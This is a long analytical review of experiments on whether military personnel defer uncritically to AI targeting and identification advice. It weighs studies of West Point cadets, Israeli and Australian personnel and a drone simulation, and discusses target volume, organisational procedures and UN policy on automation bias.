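To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose the cadets were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice. In the 258 trials with right advice, they would have started with the right answer in about 199 and the wrong one in about 59. They switched in 258 − 229 = 29 trials, so they would have accepted about 49 percent of the corrections they needed. In the 258 trials with wrong advice, they would also have started with the right answer in about 199, and they abandoned it in 20, or 10 percent. Their discrimination in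 disagreements would be 0.49 − 0.10 = 0.39.

The same calculation for the public, using its practice score of 52 percent, implies that participants accepted 20 percent of needed corrections and abandoned 35 percent of right answers. That is worse than following advice at random, so the public was probably more accurate in the easier rounds than in practice. If 65 percent of the public's first answers were right, both rates would be 28 percent and discrimination would be 0.

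These estimates are sensitive to chance. A dozen extra trials with correct advice would raise the number of corrections the cadets accepted from 29 to 41. Still, the estimates suggest that the cadets may have been better than the public at both accepting correct advice and refusing wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues had predicted that cadets would be less averse to algorithms, but dropped the prediction because the two rates matched. This analysis is based on the published totals and is not a finding of the paper. The researchers could settle the question by counting how many trials scored as aversion began with agreement.

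Calling these refusals aversion is also a problem, because an AI that is right half the time in a choice between two answers is no better than guessing. Participants who had been told that it was well tested could not have known this. But the experiment could not show that they lost anything overall by ignoring the AI, and a cadet who could identify most of the aircraft herself would have done best to ignore it completely.

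### Why the cadets might have done better

Kahn and colleagues think that West Point's training probably helped, though they say they cannot prove it. All cadets learn the basics of AI, and the academy's theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". The cadets scored .53 on the AI knowledge questions, compared with .27 for the public. Fifty-nine percent of the cadets were studying or had studied science or engineering, compared with 36 percent of the public.

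The Defense One headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents this explanation as a result. But the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to training. They compared people who had entered a military academy with people who had not, and the two groups could have differed before the cadets started classes.

The regression gives no particular support to AI education as the cause. Participants' AI background had no clear effect on whether they followed wrong advice, and the difference between cadets and the public remained after adjusting for it. Something other than measured AI background may therefore explain the difference, such as military training in general, the academy's selection of its students or the effort people put into the survey. However, the regression looked for a straight-line effect and could have missed a curve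 like the one in the earlier study.

The most obvious alternative explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. During practice, with unlimited time and a clear view, they got 77 percent right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Many members of the public either could not do the task or were not trying, so they had little reason to stick with their first answers. Those who could not tell the aircraft apart also could not check the AI's advice, even when the picture contained everything they needed. Their switching would not be uncritical deference in the sense used here.

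Kahn and colleagues adjusted for the practice score, and the gap between the groups remained. This is a reasonable but incomplete answer to the objection, because five practice rounds measure skill crudely. A person who is guessing will get four or five right almost one time in five, so adjusting for the score removes only part of the effect of the real difference in skill. It would be fairer to train civilians until they could identify the aircraft as well as the cadets could, and then give both groups the wrong advice.

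The timing of the surveys also complicates the comparison, because the public answered in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the cadets answered in 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably not changed enough to matter. The first point is convincing, but the second is harder to reconcile with their own theory, in which even a modest increase in AI background changes how much people rely on AI. They also acknowledge that the spread of AI tools since 2022 undoubtedly contributed to the cadets' higher scores on AI background. Young civilians tested in 2025 might have relied on the AI more or less than those tested in 2022, depending on how much AI background they had.

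The comparison group also came from nine countries, while the cadets attended an American academy, and the regression did not adjust for nationality. It did adjust for sex, which was sensible because men made up 72 percent of the cadets and 43 percent of the comparison group.

Whatever the public would have done under fairer conditions, the cadets rejected most of the wrong advice they received from an AI, and none of these objections affects that result. A critic who believes that servicemembers generally accept a machine's output has to explain it, and the most likely explanation is what the task left out.

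### How far the result reaches

The experiment could detect errors of commission but not errors of omission. Every participant examined every aircraft before receiving the AI's output, so the AI's failure to mark an aircraft could not cause anyone to miss it.

The cadets were also not yet officers, and fewer than half of those invited responded. They identified imaginary aircraft alone, with no superior waiting for an answer and no procedure that required them to accept the AI's. Horowitz told Defense One that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers, other branches of the armed forces and officers in mid-career or later. In Lushenko's surveys, cadets trusted AI more than senior officers did, but this is weak evidence that senior officers would follow wrong advice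 even less, because trust scores did not predict behaviour in this experiment.

Kahn and colleagues say their results are the first experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. This is plausible if they mean that no earlier experiment directly counted how often military participants abandon a right answer because an AI gives them a wrong one, but it is too broad if they mean military decision-making experiments in general. *Leading the Convoy*, an earlier simulation study, had already compared military and civilian participants and found that they perceived the same situation differently and made different decisions. It warned designers of decision-support systems that the same information may lead the two groups to different decisions. These findings support Kahn and colleagues' choice to test military participants instead of relying on civilians, and make the difference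 they found less surprising.

Other researchers have since tested military personnel in a similar way. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system and made combat decisions instead of naming aircraft.

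## Experiments on decisions to use force

The Israeli study, *Black Box Warfare*, appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. The researchers tested in two experiments how their replica system affected decisions about strikes. Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, probably wrote the article with his colleagues Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, by the same three, describes plans for such an experiment, in which military personnel would assess intelligence about targets from either AI or human analysts. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports results from a study by the three of them that match the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*.

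### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property, and it closed when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky says the three researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though he adds that this is a single study with clear limitations. Neither his essay nor the abstract gives the size of the gap or mentions any wrong recommendations.

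The preference for human analysts is evidence against the idea that servicemembers defer to software because it seems objective. If they generally did, participants should have approved more strikes when the software supplied the information. Shereshevsky complains that legal and ethical scholars have repeated the claim about automation bias so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence. Lushenko makes a similar complaint, but Shereshevsky has better evidence for it than a survey of trust, because his participants had to approve or refuse strikes.

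Comparing how people treat two advisers doesn't show whether they scrutinise either one. Suppose officers consider 100 proposed strikes, 20 of which are mistakes. They approve 90 if they believe a human analyst proposed them and 80 if they believe software did. By this measure, the officers are averse to the software. Yet the 80 strikes they approved could be the 80 sound ones, or 60 sound ones and all 20 mistakes. An experiment with no planted mistakes can't distinguish between these two cases. The finding of no automation bias therefore probably means that participants did not favour the machine over a human, and doesn't show how many bad recommendations they would have accepted from it.

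Participants seem to have been warier of the software when an error could kill more bystanders, which is reassuring. But this wariness offers less protection to a man whom the software has wrongly marked as a fighter. An estimate of civilian deaths normally leaves out the target, because it assumes that he is a legitimate one. If he is at home alone, the estimate may be zero even though the strike would kill a civilian. Participants were less averse to the software when little collateral damage was expected, and a mistake of this kind could easily be one of those cases.

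According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security, participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, as did men and conservatives. This evidence is second-hand, but the pattern is plausible. If it holds, a low opinion of the software is only one influence on an officer's decision, and a wish for revenge could outweigh it.

Shereshevsky considers the number of targets that software can produce a more serious risk than deference, since the law of war permits armies to attack lawful targets but doesn't oblige them to attack every one. He imagines a human staff that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. At that rate the system would propose 18,250 a year. If officers refused nine out of ten, they would still approve 1,825, many times more than the human staff's 100. The argument is theoretical, as he says, but it shows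 how an army could attack far more targets with AI even if its officers strongly distrusted the software.

### Does explanation improve scrutiny?

According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features, which give users information about the basis for an output, made participants less averse to the algorithm and led them to evaluate its recommendations more thoughtfully. These are separate claims, since people can accept more recommendations either because they examined them and found them sound or because the extra detail makes any recommendation look more convincing.

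In an invented example, a system makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. Without explanations, an officer accepts 56 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones. With explanations, she accepts 74 in total, which could happen in either of the ways below. Discrimination is again the difference between her acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations.

| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Discrimination |
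|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 | 6 | 62 | 0.40 |
| Explanation helps her to check | 72 | 2 | 74 | 0.80 |
| Explanation only persuades her | 60 | 14 | 74 | 0.05 |

Her aversion falls equally in both cases, but in one she has become much worse at catching errors. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to show her wrong recommendations that come with explanations.

The gap between human and AI advice could also have closed for a simpler reason. The comment on Schneier on Security describes the added information as three pieces of source data accompanying each proposed strike. If so, participants saw evidence about the target, not an explanation of how the algorithm worked. They would then have had less reason to care whether a human or an AI had assembled the evidence.

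Source data at least lets an officer check a recommendation. An officer who can see that the case rests on a telephone number may ask who was using the telephone. But the system that made the recommendation may also have selected which data to display. Another reader, Clive Robinson, objects in the comments that an analyst who can see a system's inputs can't tell whether some are missing. If the system omitted the fact that the man was a journalist, his calls to militants would look more suspicious than they were.

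An experiment could distinguish scrutiny from persuasion by attaching weak evidence to some recommendations. For example, the data might show that the telephone belonged to the suspect's brother. If explanations improved scrutiny, participants would approve fewer of the poorly supported strikes and more of the well-supported ones. If participants approved more of both kinds, the explanations would be making the software more persuasive without improving users' judgment. The published findings are compatible with either result, so they don't yet justify treating explanation as a remedy for uncritical deference.

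### Australian trainee officers and the labels they ignored

An Australian team did plant errors. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports two rounds of an experiment at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. The participants were 81 trainee officers from the army, navy and air force, 54 in the first round and 27 in the second. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, discusses the same two rounds, so the papers do not independently confirm each other. Both rounds followed a 2023 pilot study, which had suggested that labels influenced moral decisions.

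Each participant played a gunner who operated a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres away to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Civilians in the area also carried weapons, so being armed was not enough to identify someone as an enemy. The gunner could open fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

Participants watched 12 filmed scenes of about 20 seconds each and clicked a mouse to shoot. In half of the scenes, a person came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera, in military or civilian clothing. In the other half, a man or woman walked past with a gun or a phone. The researchers counted shooting as correct if the person had a rifle or gun, and holding fire as correct otherwise. Some scenes carried text labels like those of Athena AI, a commercial system that identifies objects on a screen. The labels could be right or wrong.

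The labels had no statistically significant effect in the first round. The researchers suspected that participants could see the footage too clearly to need them, so they darkened and blurred it for the second round, but the labels still had no significant effect.

| Correct decisions | Right label | No label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear footage | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Blurred footage | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

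The paper reports these percentages for the cabin scenes alone. However, they average 77.6 percent for the clear footage and 69.4 percent for the blurred, exactly the figures it gives for all the scenes together, so they probably describe both sets of scenes.

Participants plainly did not defer to the labels on a large scale, or they would have done much better with right labels than with wrong ones. But the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. In the blurred round, each kind of label accounted for roughly 108 decisions, so accuracy under two kinds of label would have to differ by about 12 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. In the clear round, the difference would have to be about 8 points. For a man with a gun in the clear footage, the researchers estimated that accuracy was 91.9 percent with a wrong label and 96.5 percent with a right one.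 A real difference of that size would mean less than half as many errors with right labels as with wrong ones, which would matter to an army, but a sample of 54 people was too small to establish it.

### How often the trainees shot unarmed people

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues write that participants tended to hesitate before shooting. They base this on two percentages from the clear footage, which they interpret as the share of correct decisions when participants should have held fire (96.1 percent) and when they should have shot (68.9 percent). Their statistical model's estimates suggest the opposite. In the cabin scenes with wrong labels, the model estimates that participants decided correctly 94 percent of the time when a person in military clothing held a rifle, but 32 percent of the time when the person held a camera. By that estimate, about two thirds of participants would have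 shot the person with the camera, and about 80 percent would have done so in the blurred footage.

The two sets of figures agree if 96.1 percent is the share of decisions to hold fire that were correct and 68.9 percent is the share of shots that were correct. According to its heading, the chart of these figures separates the results by the participant's decision, which supports this interpretation. If so, the overall accuracy of 77.6 percent implies that participants fired in about 68 percent of the clear scenes, although only about half showed an armed person. They would have shot roughly 40 percent of the unarmed people in the clear footage and half of those in the blurred footage. The trainees were not reluctant to fire, although the researchers reasonably attribute many of the errors to the camera's unusual shape.

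Correct labels produced no measurable improvement overall, even though one could have told a participant that the object was a camera. The statistical model did not estimate the effect of labels on the camera scenes separately, so reading a correct label may have saved some participants from an error. As a group, though, participants made many mistakes that better use of correct labels could have prevented, which reduces the value of their independence from the AI.

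On the other hand, the trainees had good reason to disregard the labels, because about half were wrong. A participant who always followed them would have decided correctly about half the time, far less often than the trainees did on their own. The briefing had also warned them that labels could be inaccurate. Many reported that after noticing the first mistake, they stopped trusting the AI even when it was right. The researchers recommend that future experiments use a system that is right 80 percent of the time. People who gave up on such a system after one error would be ignoring useful advice.

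Participants' accounts of the labels were less clear-cut than their decisions. After correct labels in the clear footage, 51.8 percent said the labels had not affected them. Far fewer said so in the blurred round, where 37.7 percent reported a positive effect from correct labels and 45.2 percent reported a negative effect from wrong ones. Participants were more confident in the blurred round, although they made more mistakes. The labels might have helped some people and confused others without changing the average, or participants might have misjudged what influenced them.

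Dobos and colleagues suggest that people prefer what they see for themselves to information from an unfamiliar device. They note that optimists and pessimists about military AI both assume that its users will pay attention to it. This is a useful correction to both, but the trainees could ignore the AI unusually easily. They had one person to watch and none of the competing tasks that tend to make people complacent about automation, and some complained that the scenes were too slow.

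### A robot's advice about whether to kill

People were much more willing to follow a machine in an experiment where they could no longer see the evidence. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested 135 people, apparently civilians, in a simulation of drone warfare. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One of the images then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence.

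A humanoid robot then gave its opinion. Some participants faced a life-sized robot and others saw it projected on a screen, but this made no difference to how much they followed it. The robot said that it was programmed to process imagery but could make mistakes, and that the decisions were theirs. The researchers had already reminded everyone that mistakes could kill children. After hearing the robot, each participant identified the target again and decided whether to fire a missile.

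The robot's opinions were random, and it disagreed with participants in half of the rounds, whether or not they were right. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time, and 61.9 percent of the time they reversed the decision to kill or spare that their first answer implied. When it agreed, they kept their identification in 98.8 percent of cases. Their first answers were right in 72.1 percent of rounds, but after the robot disagreed, their accuracy fell to 53.8 percent, only slightly better than chance.

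These figures allow a rough estimate of how well participants distinguished good advice from bad. Suppose that their first answers were also 72.1 percent right in the rounds where the robot disagreed. Let *a* be the share of right answers they abandoned and *b* the share of wrong answers they corrected. Then:

0.721*a* + 0.279*b* = 0.583 (all reversals)

0.721(1 − *a*) + 0.279*b* = 0.538 (final accuracy)

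Solving these gives *a* = 0.53 and *b* = 0.72, so participants gave up 53 percent of their right answers and accepted 72 percent of the corrections they needed. Their discrimination was therefore about 0.19, and they leaned towards accepting the robot's view. As estimated from their published totals, the West Point cadets gave up only about 10 percent of their right answers.

This is strong evidence of over-reliance, since participants would have scored better by ignoring the robot. It is weaker evidence of uncritical deference, because the symbol was no longer visible and participants could not check the advice against it. They could only compare the advice with their own uncertain memory, and many apparently did. Those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had an average initial confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who reversed. Participants who were wrong at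 first were also more likely to reverse.

Participants also could not easily have discovered that the robot was guessing, since nobody told them which answers were right. In principle, the number of disagreements was a clue. If a person is right 72 percent of the time and the robot 90 percent, and their errors are unrelated, they disagree with probability (0.72 × 0.10) + (0.28 × 0.90) = 0.32, or in about 4 rounds out of 12. The robot disagreed in 6, but two extra disagreements could easily be chance, and a participant unsure of her own memory would have blamed herself first.

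Holbrook and colleagues interpret the reversals as trust in the robot's competence. Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to follow it, which supports trust over simple obedience as the explanation. But they may have rated it as intelligent because they had already decided to follow it. The robot spoke, gestured and commented on their choices, unlike a line of text on a gunner's screen. Its appearance probably explains little of the effect. Giving the robot a physical body made no difference, and a second experiment, in which participants also reversed most of their decisions, found only modestly more trust in the most humanlike virtual robot than in the least humanlike.

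The researchers say they did not intend the task to reproduce how armed forces identify targets. It resembles the part of the work in which an officer must act on information she can't look at again much more than it resembles the work of an analyst who can open the photograph.

### Responsibility and moral advice

In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, Salatino and colleagues (2025) had military cadets play drone operators who decided whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. Some trials posed a moral problem and others did not. The researchers concluded that the AI's behaviour affected the cadets' moral decisions.

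People can be influenced by an AI's advice without trusting it too much. If enemies and civilians are both present, thoughtful officers may disagree about whether to attack, so there may be no right answer against which to score the advice. A cadet who changes her mind may have deferred to the AI, or it may have drawn her attention to something she had underrated. Still, the result suggests that military training doesn't prevent people from being swayed by a machine's advice.

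The cadets also reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either of two AIs. Yet in the morally difficult situations, an implicit measure of their sense of agency, the feeling of causing one's own actions and their effects, rose. An implicit measure infers this feeling without asking about it. The cadets may therefore have felt that they were acting while believing that they were less to blame.

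A person who expects to share the blame has less reason to look for errors. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues use the term "moral buffering" for deferring to a machine partly to protect oneself from guilt. This could plausibly lead people to approve AI advice carelessly, but the cadets' lower ratings of responsibility don't show that they checked less. An operator could feel less responsible and still study the evidence out of habit from her training.

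Participants in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot and human advisers in military ethical decisions, openly doubted a machine's moral judgment. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another found the robot useful for intelligence but not for advice. None mentioned following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave reasons, such as that fewer people would die. But people seldom describe themselves as blind followers, and they can find a reason as easily after accepting a recommendation as before. The comments are therefore better evidence of what participants objected to than of how much the robot swayed them. Participants seem to have distinguished between a machine's factual claims and its moral judgment, which suggests that an officer might reject its advice on whether to strike but accept its claim that a building contains fighters. If that claim is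 wrong, making the moral decision herself will do little to protect the people inside.

### Why the results differ

The four main studies gave people different kinds of advice and different means of testing it.

| Study | Participants | Task | Could they check the advice? | Was it ever wrong? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Approve or refuse strikes using a replica targeting system | More easily with the added information | No wrong advice reported | Preference for human analysts; more information reduced it |
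| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | Shoot or hold fire at a person on screen | Yes, by looking | Yes, about half of the labels | No significant effect of labels |
| Holbrook and colleagues, first experiment | 135 people, apparently civilians | Identify a target from memory and decide whether to fire | Only against memory | Yes, it was random | 58.3% of identifications reversed after disagreement |
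| Salatino and colleagues | Military cadets | Decide whether to attack as a drone operator | They knew about enemies and collateral risk | Moral trials may have had no single right answer | AI influenced decisions; reported responsibility fell |

Some of the disagreement comes from what the studies measured. The Israeli study compared software with human analysts, while Holbrook and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a robot contradicted them. The same people could therefore show both "aversion" and "over-trust". If a human adviser had persuaded Holbrook's participants to reverse 70 percent of their answers, they would have been averse to the robot by the Israeli measure, even though they followed the robot's random opinions more than half the time.

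The rest probably has more to do with how well people could judge for themselves. The Australian trainees could see the object and were confident, often wrongly, about what it was. Holbrook's participants had only an uncertain memory of a symbol, and those who gave way were the less confident ones. But confidence is a poor substitute for checking, because it kept the trainees from learning from right labels as well as from being misled by wrong ones.

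Seeing the machine make a mistake may also matter. The Australian briefing said that labels could be wrong, and the robot called itself fallible, so a warning can't explain the difference. But the Australian trainees could see when a label contradicted what was on the screen, whereas Holbrook's participants never found out whether the robot had been right. Officers who approve strikes may more often be in the position of Holbrook's participants, because an error in a file about someone's identity is harder to see than a camera mislabelled as a rifle.

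The effect of military service is less clear. The study that found the clearest over-trust apparently tested civilians, and the studies that found aversion or indifference tested military personnel, but the tasks differed too much for the comparison to prove much. To test this, researchers could give Holbrook's memory task to serving officers or show the Australian scenes to civilians. They could also vary how often the advice was right.

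Experiments would also need to test advice to hold fire. In the Israeli study, participants who distrusted the software were less likely to approve a strike, so their distrust could spare lives. Holbrook's participants were less likely to reverse their answer if they had first identified the target as an ally, which suggests a similar reluctance to kill on a machine's advice. But the Australian trainees shot many people who were holding cameras, including some whom the software had labelled correctly. Those people would have been safer if the trainees had deferred to the software.

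## From experiments to military units at war

Most of the military participants in these experiments did not defer to the software on any large scale. To conclude that servicemembers at war don't defer either, one has to assume that war doesn't change how people treat advice, or that it makes them more critical. The experiments can't support that assumption, because none of them compared servicemembers' behavior in a test with their behavior at war. They do count against the claim that servicemembers accept a machine's output whatever the circumstances. But critics who attribute deference to haste, exhaustion and pressure from superiors can accept all of the results.

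The critics face the same problem when they cite Skitka's flight simulation. The students in it watched gauges in a laboratory, and that task can't represent an officer's work at war if a few minutes of identifying aircraft can't.

### What a short test leaves out

People probably take more care than usual when they know researchers are recording their answers, so a test would probably understate deference. This effect may have been weak among the West Point cadets, though, since they earned the same small course credit however well they answered. A cadet who had stopped paying attention could have confirmed her first answer every time, and the researchers would have counted her as resisting wrong advice.

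Superiors and legal advisers also observe units at war, and their effect on a unit's decisions depends on what they reward. One source said of Gospel that the army judged analysts by how many targets they generated, which would give them a reason to approve the targets it suggests.

Fatigue probably pushes people towards whatever takes the least effort, which may differ between the test and the job. The easiest choice for a tired cadet was to keep the answer she had already given. A tired officer whose software proposes a target and waits for approval may find it easiest to approve. Fatigue could therefore make the same person less likely to follow the AI in the experiment but more likely to follow it in a targeting cell. The cadet survey provides no evidence on this because it was short, taking a median of 12 minutes according to Kahn and colleagues.

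Fear could make people more or less likely to defer to a machine, depending on what it recommends. The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries accepted information that fitted the threat they expected, which suggests that frightened people will follow a warning more readily than advice to hold fire. In *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs wargames at the Hoover Institution, describes players on the brink of nuclear war who had no good way to win or back down. They received a cyber weapon to use against the enemy's nuclear command system and were told that its effects were uncertain. Schneider reports that they wished the uncertainty away, particularly if they knew little about nuclear strategy. The parallel is loose, because the players were using a weapon rather than taking advice. Still, people with no good options may be too ready to believe in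 a technology that offers them one.

The evidence on workload is better, and it suggests more deference in war, since the 2010 review linked complacency to competing tasks. The cadets were short of time but had no other tasks, while officers at war can be far busier. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, writes that some 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, or one every 86 seconds. Many teams presumably worked in parallel, so this rate doesn't show how long an officer had for each target. Marijan worries that such a pace turns human judgment into a procedural step, but she offers arguments for this rather than measurements.

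The cadets also worked alone, whereas several people usually handle a recommendation before a strike. Whether more people reduce errors depends partly on how independently they judge. Suppose each of two officers follows 8.3 percent of wrong recommendations, the rate that Kahn and colleagues estimated for the cadets. If they judge independently, both will follow only about 0.7 percent (0.083 × 0.083). If the second officer approves whatever the first approves, the rate stays at 8.3 percent, and it will be higher if the first officer takes less care because she expects a colleague to catch her mistakes. The 2010 review concluded that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals, although most of its evidence was civilian.

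Orders can increase or reduce soldiers' deference to AI. An army can require a second source for every target, or it can teach its crews to trust the system, as the US Army did with the Patriot. The cadets had no orders about how to treat the advice, so their results don't show how much an instruction would have changed their behaviour.

### Getting used to a system that is usually right

The advice in the cadet experiment was wrong about half the time. Each cadet received advice in roughly nine of the ten rounds, so she saw four or five wrong recommendations within minutes. An analyst whose software was right 98 percent of the time would see that many only after about 220 recommendations, and by then she might have stopped looking for errors.

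Lyell and Coiera's review gives some reason to expect this habituation, since it found more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate aids. If the same happens in a targeting cell, a short test in which the AI often errs will understate how often experienced users follow a wrong recommendation. However, the review compared steady accuracy with varying accuracy, which is not quite the difference between a reliable targeting system and an experimental adviser that is no better than chance. The review makes the understatement likely but doesn't show how large it would be.

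People can also get used to a poor system. An analyst learns that a recommendation was wrong only if somebody tells her or she sees evidence of it. If she forwards 50 targets a day and never hears about them again, software that is wrong one time in ten may seem to her as dependable as software that is wrong one time in a thousand.

Repeated use can also lead people to disregard a system, as with the Australian trainees who gave up on the labels after noticing a mistake. Users may learn to ignore a system if its errors are obvious. Targeting errors are often hidden, especially when the question is whether a man belongs to an armed group, and users who don't see the errors learn to approve the system's output, so approval seems the more likely result in targeting.

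Kahn and colleagues conclude that "with training and habituation" military users can apply AI safely and effectively. Their experiment provides little evidence about habituation, since it lasted only minutes and gave participants no information about how their advisers were performing. Researchers could study habituation by having analysts use a mostly accurate system for several weeks, planting one error near the start and another near the end, and comparing how many analysts catch each.

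### When the organisation defers

An officer may doubt a system that her unit still follows. Organisational deference here means that a unit acts on a recommendation that nobody in the chain of command had the time, evidence and authority to refuse, even though the organisation could have arranged for somebody to have all three.

Kahn and colleagues accept that something like this could happen. They write that if standard operating procedures required personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warranted, the results could be harmful, but the cause would be a decision high in the organisation and not an operator's automation bias. This does not support the claim that servicemembers are credulous, because a person can follow a bad order without believing the machine. But Dorsey and Bo, whom Kahn and colleagues cite on the subject, are concerned with how software can displace human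 judgment in legally significant decisions. On that question, Kahn and colleagues have allowed that the critics could be right and that testing individual cadets would not settle it.

They have not conceded that armies actually have such procedures, so the critics still have to show this for each army.

The organisation and the operator can also both be at fault. Few procedures would tell officers outright to believe the software. A more likely rule would require a written reason for refusing a target but not for approving one. If a refusal takes five minutes to write up and an approval takes ten seconds, an officer with 100 targets to clear before her shift ends could refuse any one of them, but not many. If she then approves a doubtful target without reviewing it, she has deferred uncritically, and the people who wrote the rule made it likely that she would.

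Kahn and colleagues suggest team experiments to study the effect of procedures. Researchers could randomly assign teams to a rule that makes rejecting a recommendation laborious or to one that makes approving it laborious. They could then give every team the same recommendations, some with planted errors, and count the errors each team approved. They should also ask members beforehand how far they trust the system. If equally sceptical teams approved many more errors when rejection was laborious, the procedure would be responsible for the difference. If the rules made no difference, the result would count against the critics.

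### More recommendations, more errors

Even a low rate of deference can lead to many bad strikes if the software produces enough recommendations. The number of errors that people approve is

approved errors = recommendations × share that are wrong × share of the wrong ones that people follow

In a hypothetical example, a system makes 1,000 recommendations, and 10 percent of them are wrong. The table uses the cadets' rate of 8.3 percent for careful officers and a rate of 50 percent for careless ones.

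| Recommendations | Wrong | Share of wrong ones followed | Errors approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 8.3% | about 8 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 8.3% | 83 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |

Careful officers who receive ten times as many recommendations approve more errors than careless officers who receive the original number. To bring the 83 errors back down to 8, the careful officers would have to follow fewer than 1 percent of the wrong recommendations, or the developers would have to cut the system's error rate from 10 percent to 1 percent.

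The careful officers also approve many more sound targets, so the proportion of errors among their strikes hasn't changed. An army that would have attacked all of those targets anyway makes the same errors sooner. If it attacks more targets because the software provides more, the additional deaths result from the larger number of strikes.

The example assumes that officers check each recommendation just as carefully when they receive more of them, which is probably wrong. If recommendations increase tenfold and the number of officers doesn't, they have less time for each one and may follow more of the wrong ones. In the worst case, the number of errors they approve rises from 8 to 500.

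Shereshevsky argues in his May 2026 essay for the Carnegie Endowment that the number of targets would matter even if the software made no errors. Armies have often attacked fewer targets than the law allowed, for moral or practical reasons or because they could not find and strike more. He and Yuval Shany, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, call this the principle of restraint. Software that finds lawful targets quickly removes one of the practical limits, so an army can come closer to attacking as many targets as the law permits.

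The rule of proportionality doesn't prevent this. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and armies apply it to one attack at a time. If software lets an army carry out 1,000 lawful attacks instead of 100, and each kills one civilian, 1,000 civilians die instead of 100, even though every attack passes the test and an officer may have examined each one carefully.

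Shereshevsky and Shany therefore consider a stricter rule for strikes that rely on decision-support systems. The law could presume a strike illegal if expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that lawyers would have to define a high-value target, and that a defender might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians. He also leaves open whether an army in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software, or would pursue as many targets as its human staff could find. The answer probably differs between armies, because an army short of bombs or aircraft can't strike an unlimited number of targets.

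### What states have asked for

States have paid more attention to bias in the people who use AI than to the number of targets it produces. In the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, they say that personnel who use military AI or approve its use should be trained well enough to understand its limits, judge when to use it and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. It covers decision-support systems but is not legally binding.

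The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have a narrower subject. States hold them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, and a group of governmental experts worked on a text from 2024 to 2026. Its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), says that states should "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", train operators and those in the chain of command, and provide interfaces that people can understand. A May 2025 draft referred to measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" the bias. The December draft drops the explicit mention of detection, which armies would need in order to know whether the other measures were working.

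The draft describes an autonomous weapon as a system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. A program that only nominates targets for an officer to approve would fall outside this description, so the clause on automation bias would not apply to most of the systems in this dispute. The draft also calls for restrictions on how many engagements a weapon can undertake by itself, but not on how many targets software may present to a human.

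The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a later meeting, the experts' chair says that the agreed text includes a broad range of measures to reduce risk. But according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. Human Rights Watch doesn't list automation bias or training among the losses, although this alone doesn't prove that both remained. The losses still bear on deference, because an operator would find it harder to question a weapon whose behaviour she could neither predict nor trace.

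Not all states thought they were accepting new duties. Before the adoption, Turkey's delegate said that the references to control and human judgment set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law, according to a United Nations transcript.

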